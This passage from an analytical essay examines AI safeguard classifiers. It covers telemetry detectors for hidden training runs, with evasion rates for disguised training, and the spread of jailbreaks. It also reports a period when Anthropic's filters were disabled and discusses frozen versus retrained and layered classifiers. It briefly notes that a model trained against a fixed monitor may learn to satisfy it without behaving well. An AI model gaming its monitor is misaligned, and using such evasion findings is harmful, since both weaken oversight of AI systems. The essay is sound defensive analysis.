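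A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add classifiers and update them. The classifiers protect against misuse by the company's own customers but not by people who run the model themselves. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model would be safe enough without any safeguards.

### Detecting hidden training

Some proposals for regulating AI would require companies to report large training runs, so regulators would need a way to detect runs that companies hide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that distinguishes training a model from other uses of a chip, such as running a finished model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature and power use, and doesn't need access to the model or its data.

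In each of five rounds, the researchers disguised training in new ways, measured how often the existing detector caught it, and then retrained the detector. This produced 20 families of disguise. They also tested each family on a detector trained on all the others, to estimate how well a detector would handle an unfamiliar disguise. The ranges below run from the hardest family to detect in each round to the easiest.

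| Round | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after training on the same family | Caught after training only on other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the detector works | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

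Every round had at least one new disguise that often got past the frozen detector, and retraining the detector on that disguise fixed the problem. Training on other disguises also helped, but much less once the evader could study the detector's internal workings. A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep those workings secret, although the earlier theory of classifiers suggests that such secrets may leak.

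Part of the rise in the last column over the first four rounds may reflect familiarity rather than growing general skill, because some later disguises built on earlier ones. A family left out of training could therefore still have close relatives in it. The same researchers designed both the disguises and the detector, and an outside team with money at stake might think of something quite different.

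Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the defender an advantage. Training a model on a text takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same text, and an evader can hide the extra computation only by training less or training more slowly, which is a real disadvantage. But running a finished model on three times as much text takes about as much computation as training does, so heavy energy use can't prove that a chip is training.

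False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods in which chips weren't training. If a regulator monitored 10,000 chips that only ran finished models, about 300 of them would look suspicious at any time. The regulator could trust the readings only if they came from hardware that the chip's owner couldn't tamper with.

### Where the biological comparison breaks down

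Unlike weeds, people can plan an attack and tell others what worked. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day. The odds model measures time in generations, which here may be only as long as it takes to copy a message.

Fast sharing of jailbreaks also helps the developer, who can read the same posts. A jailbreak kept private may therefore be more dangerous than one that spreads widely.

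A miss can also do more harm with an AI safeguard than with weed control. A farmer who kills 95% of the weeds may have a good harvest, but a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts to build a biological weapon could still fail catastrophically. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid retraining may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because retraining starts only after something has gone wrong.

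The harm from one miss depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, though it admits that a shorter exchange might be enough. If an attacker needs 30 answers and each request independently has a 5% chance of getting through, he would have to send about 600 requests, and the classifier would flag about 570 of them. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works for every question, so developers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

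Unlike a farmer, a developer can also ban whoever is behind the attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker with one account then has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing it. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to 63%. Bans therefore work much better if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how the company tracks groups that misuse its models.

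A single flag isn't enough to justify a ban. If a classifier flags 500 of every million requests and ten of those 500 are real attacks, banning every flagged user would punish 49 innocent people for each attacker. Repeated flags are much stronger evidence.

Logs help only if the system keeps them and someone reviews them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking classifiers and the records that would have alerted reviewers on platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to Claude models through these platforms. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read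 those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It had published its reassuring February 2026 report while this gap was still open. In that report, it also said it had given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks because the results hadn't been useful enough.

A model can adapt to a fixed safeguard, just as its users can. Training a model against a fixed monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor without behaving well, a risk that thezvi raises in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

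### The case for freezing a safeguard

Retraining takes less than an hour, but thorough testing takes far longer. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 system. If the company retrains the classifier the next day, those results describe a version no longer in use. The May 2025 safeguards report acknowledges that its best evidence came from earlier classifiers, and warns that the smaller ones in use might be easier to jailbreak.

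A frozen classifier also makes tests repeatable. If two laboratories get different results from the same version, they can look for a mistake in their methods. If the classifier changed between the tests, they can't tell whether the difference came from the classifier or their methods.

To find out why a system blocked a researcher in March, auditors also need the version that was running then. Certification depends on knowing which version a certificate covers. A developer that updates often can partly meet these needs by keeping every old version and recording when each was in use.

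Freezing a classifier also prevents poisoning. The constitutional method reduces this risk even when the classifier is updated, because most of its training data comes from written rules rather than users. But Anthropic says it also regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, which could give attackers some influence over them.

Freezing a classifier doesn't keep the risk constant, because attackers can learn to get past it. A certificate may still describe the classifier accurately long after they do.

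### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers make some changes to medical devices that use AI under a plan it has authorised in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's approval for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan" instead, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new application.

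For example, a company whose software detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could promise to release the new version only if that version detects at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms.

A regulator could similarly let an AI developer retrain a safeguard classifier on new jailbreaks at any time, provided the new version still blocked a stored set of old attacks and refused no more than an agreed share of harmless requests. Changing the constitution or removing a classifier would require a new review.

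However, unlike tumours, attackers can study the classifier meant to detect them. A classifier could pass every stored test and still fail against people who had adapted to it, so a plan for AI safeguards would also need regular testing by human attackers. The FDA's scheme shows that a regulator can approve a process for making changes, but it is not evidence of how well this works against an adversary.

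### Staged updates, layers and independent detectors

Anthropic already releases some updates in stages. It generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change to its classifiers. For the 2026 system, it also ran a month-long "shadow" deployment, in which the new classifiers scored real traffic without deciding what to block. Shadow testing is a good way to measure refusals before they affect users, but it reveals little about missed attacks, because attackers aren't trying to get past classifiers that don't block anything. A month is also too long to wait when a jailbreak is circulating, so developers need a faster procedure for emergencies.

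None of these accounts compares staged updates with immediate ones. Staging is sensible mainly because it catches mistakes while they are easy to fix.

Another arrangement keeps a core fixed and changes the layers around it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on the unguarded model, so replaceable layers can add a lot of protection. It is less certain whether one of the classifiers should also stay fixed. Old releases of SpamAssassin sometimes caught spam that newer ones missed, so a permanent classifier might catch old jailbreaks that a retrained one no longer catches, but nobody in these studies tested that.

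The evidence is strongest for combining detectors that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers. A probe and a separate classifier did much better together than either alone. They also beat a pair of separate classifiers that needed more computation. This is partly because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The results are consistent with those for bacteria facing two phages and for well-dosed herbicide mixtures.

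The comparison is slightly too favourable, because the researchers set each detector's weight using the same attacks on which they measured success. Those attacks were also already on record, so nobody had designed them to get past the combination. The later human testing is more convincing on that point, since people attacked the whole system and caused only one serious failure.

The probe and the classifier are also not fully independent, because both were trained on examples based on the same written rules. A danger that the rules leave out could get past both, much as a single mechanism can protect blackgrass from every herbicide in a mixture.
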